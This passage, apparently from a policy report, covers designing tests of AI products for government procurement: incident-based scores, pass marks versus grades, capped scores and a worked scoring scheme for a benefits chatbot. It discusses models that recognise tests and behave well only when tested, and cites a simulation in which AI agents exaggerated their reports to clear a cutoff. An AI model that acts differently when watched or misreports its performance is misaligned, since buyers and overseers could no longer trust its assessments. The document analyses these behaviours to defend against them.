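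In *Dynamic Test Design*, Cetemen and Dilmé (2026) studied repeated tests of a seller who might manipulate the evidence. They found that a buyer who can commit to a plan should keep the test constant throughout the trial period, even when she is nearly certain whether the seller is good. She can still change the questions, because "constant" refers to how the test produces passes and failures.

### Scores that follow incidents

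A buyer could also lower a developer's score, or hold back part of its payment, after a serious incident. A model can't avoid this by recognising a test, because the score depends on what happens in use. Credit rating agencies similarly learn from defaults, but the approach is untested in AI contracts and has several problems.

Serious incidents are rare, so a clean record is weak evidence that a developer is careful. If a careful developer has a 1% chance of a serious incident each year and a careless one has a 5% chance, then over a three-year contract the careful developer has a 97% chance of a clean record and the careless one has an 86% chance. Smaller incidents are more common and would give the buyer more data, but a chatbot that often makes small mistakes isn't necessarily the one most likely to cause a disaster.

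Developers would also have a reason to hide incidents. A buyer can weaken it by setting a much larger penalty for incidents it discovers than for those the developer reports. If a reported incident costs the developer $0.5 million and a concealed one costs $5 million if discovered, hiding an incident saves money on average only when the chance of discovery is below 10%.

Scoring sellers on outcomes can lead them to turn down risky customers. Ederer and colleagues cite research in which American hospital report cards led doctors and hospitals to avoid sick patients. An AI developer could similarly protect its record by refusing customers in risky fields such as cybersecurity, even if its product was the safest available. The buyer would need to adjust scores for how much each product is used and for what, which is difficult when the developer owns most of the data.

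Incident scores also lag behind releases. By the time an investigator has traced an incident to a flaw in a model released in January, customers may be using one released in June. The developer should still lose marks for releasing the flawed model, but the lower score may be a poor guide to the current product.

### Pass marks and grades

A pass mark gives a developer just below it a strong reason to gain one more point by any means, and gives a developer above it no reason to improve. The auditors' readings in Gujarat clustered just below the legal limit, as one would expect from this incentive.

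*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examined the same problem in a simulation in which AI agents competed for a limited number of places. It looked at agents whose honest report fell just short of the cutoff but who could report something better. With the cutoff alone, exaggerating was the best choice in every case. When the agents also earned points for accuracy, exaggerating was best in only 28% of cases. It was still sometimes the best choice because a small exaggeration lowers the accuracy score only slightly, while winning a place is worth a lot.

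These calculations estimate what would benefit companies, so they don't show how often real companies would cheat. The 100% figure is also unsurprising, since nothing in that version deterred exaggeration.

Grades spread the reward more evenly than a single pass mark does. If a $10 million contract depends on scoring 85, moving from 84 to 85 earns a developer $10 million, and no other point earns anything. If each point instead adds $0.2 million to the payment, a faked point earns only $0.2 million, and a developer at 95 still has a reason to reach 96. But an averaged grade, like an ESG rating, can hide a serious weakness in one area.

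A buyer can combine the two. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes a tool for grading how well AI agents follow their instructions. Its final score is the weighted average of all the item scores or the lowest score on any critical item, whichever is lower:

final score = min(lowest critical score, weighted average)

An agent that averages 90 but gets 40 on a critical item therefore ends up with 40. The tool also changes which items are critical. Whether the task ended in the right state normally carries little weight, but it becomes critical if the agent does something it should have refused, such as completing a forbidden booking. After an incident, a buyer could likewise make the failed safeguard a critical item in the next assessment.

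### Models that recognise tests and products that change monthly

These designs come mostly from research on people and firms. AI adds two complications. The product itself may detect that it is being tested, and the developer may replace it a month after the assessment.

| Design | If the model recognises tests | If the product changes monthly |
|---|---|---|
| Lower weight on manipulable indicators | Helps if the buyer trusts recognisable tests less | Works until the cost of faking changes |
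| Higher pass mark | Does little, because faking is almost free | Needs a new test for each version |
| Secret questions | Does little if the model can recognise unfamiliar tests | Works if the buyer keeps writing questions |
| Random weights | Does little, because the model can behave well on every subject | Needs a new draw for each assessment |
| Tests by the buyer in everyday use | Works if the tests look like real work | Works if the buyer can automate them |
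| Scores tied to incidents | Still works | Works, but often too late |

Tests run by the buyer are the hardest to game, as long as the model can't tell them from real work. A ministry, for example, could build them from its own past cases, with personal details removed, and send them through the same software that its staff use. It is easier to disguise a test that involves sorting benefit claims than one that involves a dangerous request, which may look suspicious however carefully the tester words it.

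Running more tests doesn't solve the problem, because a model may recognise the tests and behave well in them. Suppose each test has a 10% chance of exposing a developer that has faked compliance. Four independent tests would raise the chance to 34%, enough to deter faking in the earlier example. But if the model recognises nine out of ten tests, each test has only a 1% chance of exposing the developer, and the buyer would need 33 tests to deter faking. If the model recognises something that all the tests have in common, no number of tests will be enough.

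A full assessment of every version would cost too much for products that change every month. The buyer could instead run a short automated test on every update and a full assessment once or twice a year, at times the developer can't predict. The buyer would also need the right to keep the old version until the new one passes, which M-25-22 allows agencies to negotiate. A developer might split a large change into several small ones, so the buyer should compare each version with the last one that had a full assessment.

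### A specimen scheme for one contract

Suppose a ministry wants a chatbot to answer the public's questions about benefits. The contract is worth $10 million, and the developer updates the product every month. Safety counts for 30 of the 100 marks that decide who wins. The field evidence in the table comes from other markets, so it supports the design of each part but doesn't prove that the design would work for AI.

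| Part | Rule | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of assessor | An official assigns and pays the assessor, and another team repeats some of the tests | Field evidence (pollution audits in India) |
| Weights | Indicators that are easier to manipulate count for less | Field evidence (phone users in Kenya) |
| Pass mark | Products need 85 for resisting misuse, although the ministry would accept a true 80 | Theory only |
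| Questions | The ministry publishes the subjects first and the questions after the award | Theory only |
| Recognition of tests | Assessors run tasks with and without signs of a test, and count the worse result | Theory only |
| Cap | The final score can't exceed the lower of the scores for misuse and data protection | Untested |
| Timing of re-tests | The ministry tests the delivered product at unpredictable times | Field evidence (fish markets in Chile) |
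| Amount of re-testing | The ministry doesn't relax the tests after good results | Theory only |
| Penalty | A developer that faked results loses the contract and pays $10 million | Theory only |
| Updates | Each new version must pass a short test before it replaces the old one | Untested |
| Incidents | A reported incident costs $0.5 million and a concealed one costs $5 million | Untested |

The scheme leaves out random weights, because large developers can probably afford the gamble and the draw would be hard to explain to the losers. Three bidders might score as follows:

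| | Weight | Bidder A | Bidder B | Bidder C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting misuse | 50% | 88 | 86 | 70 |
| Truthfulness | 25% | 80 | 100 | 95 |
| Data protection | 20% | 85 | 60 | 95 |
| Documents | 5% | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| Simple average | | 78.25 | 86.5 | 90 |
| Weighted average | | 84 | 85 | 82.75 |
| Final score | | 84 | 60 | Fails |

Bidder C has the best simple average, partly because of its excellent documents, but it falls below the pass mark for resisting misuse. Bidder B has the highest weighted average, but its weak data protection caps its score at 60. Bidder A gets 25.2 of the 30 safety marks and Bidder B gets 18. Bidder B could still win on price or performance, so a ministry that considers data protection essential should set a pass mark for it too.

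The numbers in the scheme are guesses, and the ministry would have to adjust them. It should be especially careful with the pass mark of 85, because the right margin above 80 depends on how hard it is to fake a point, and that may take almost no effort for a model that recognises tests. If the ministry can't afford the whole scheme, it should start by choosing the assessor itself and re-testing the delivered product without warning, because these two measures have the best evidence behind them.
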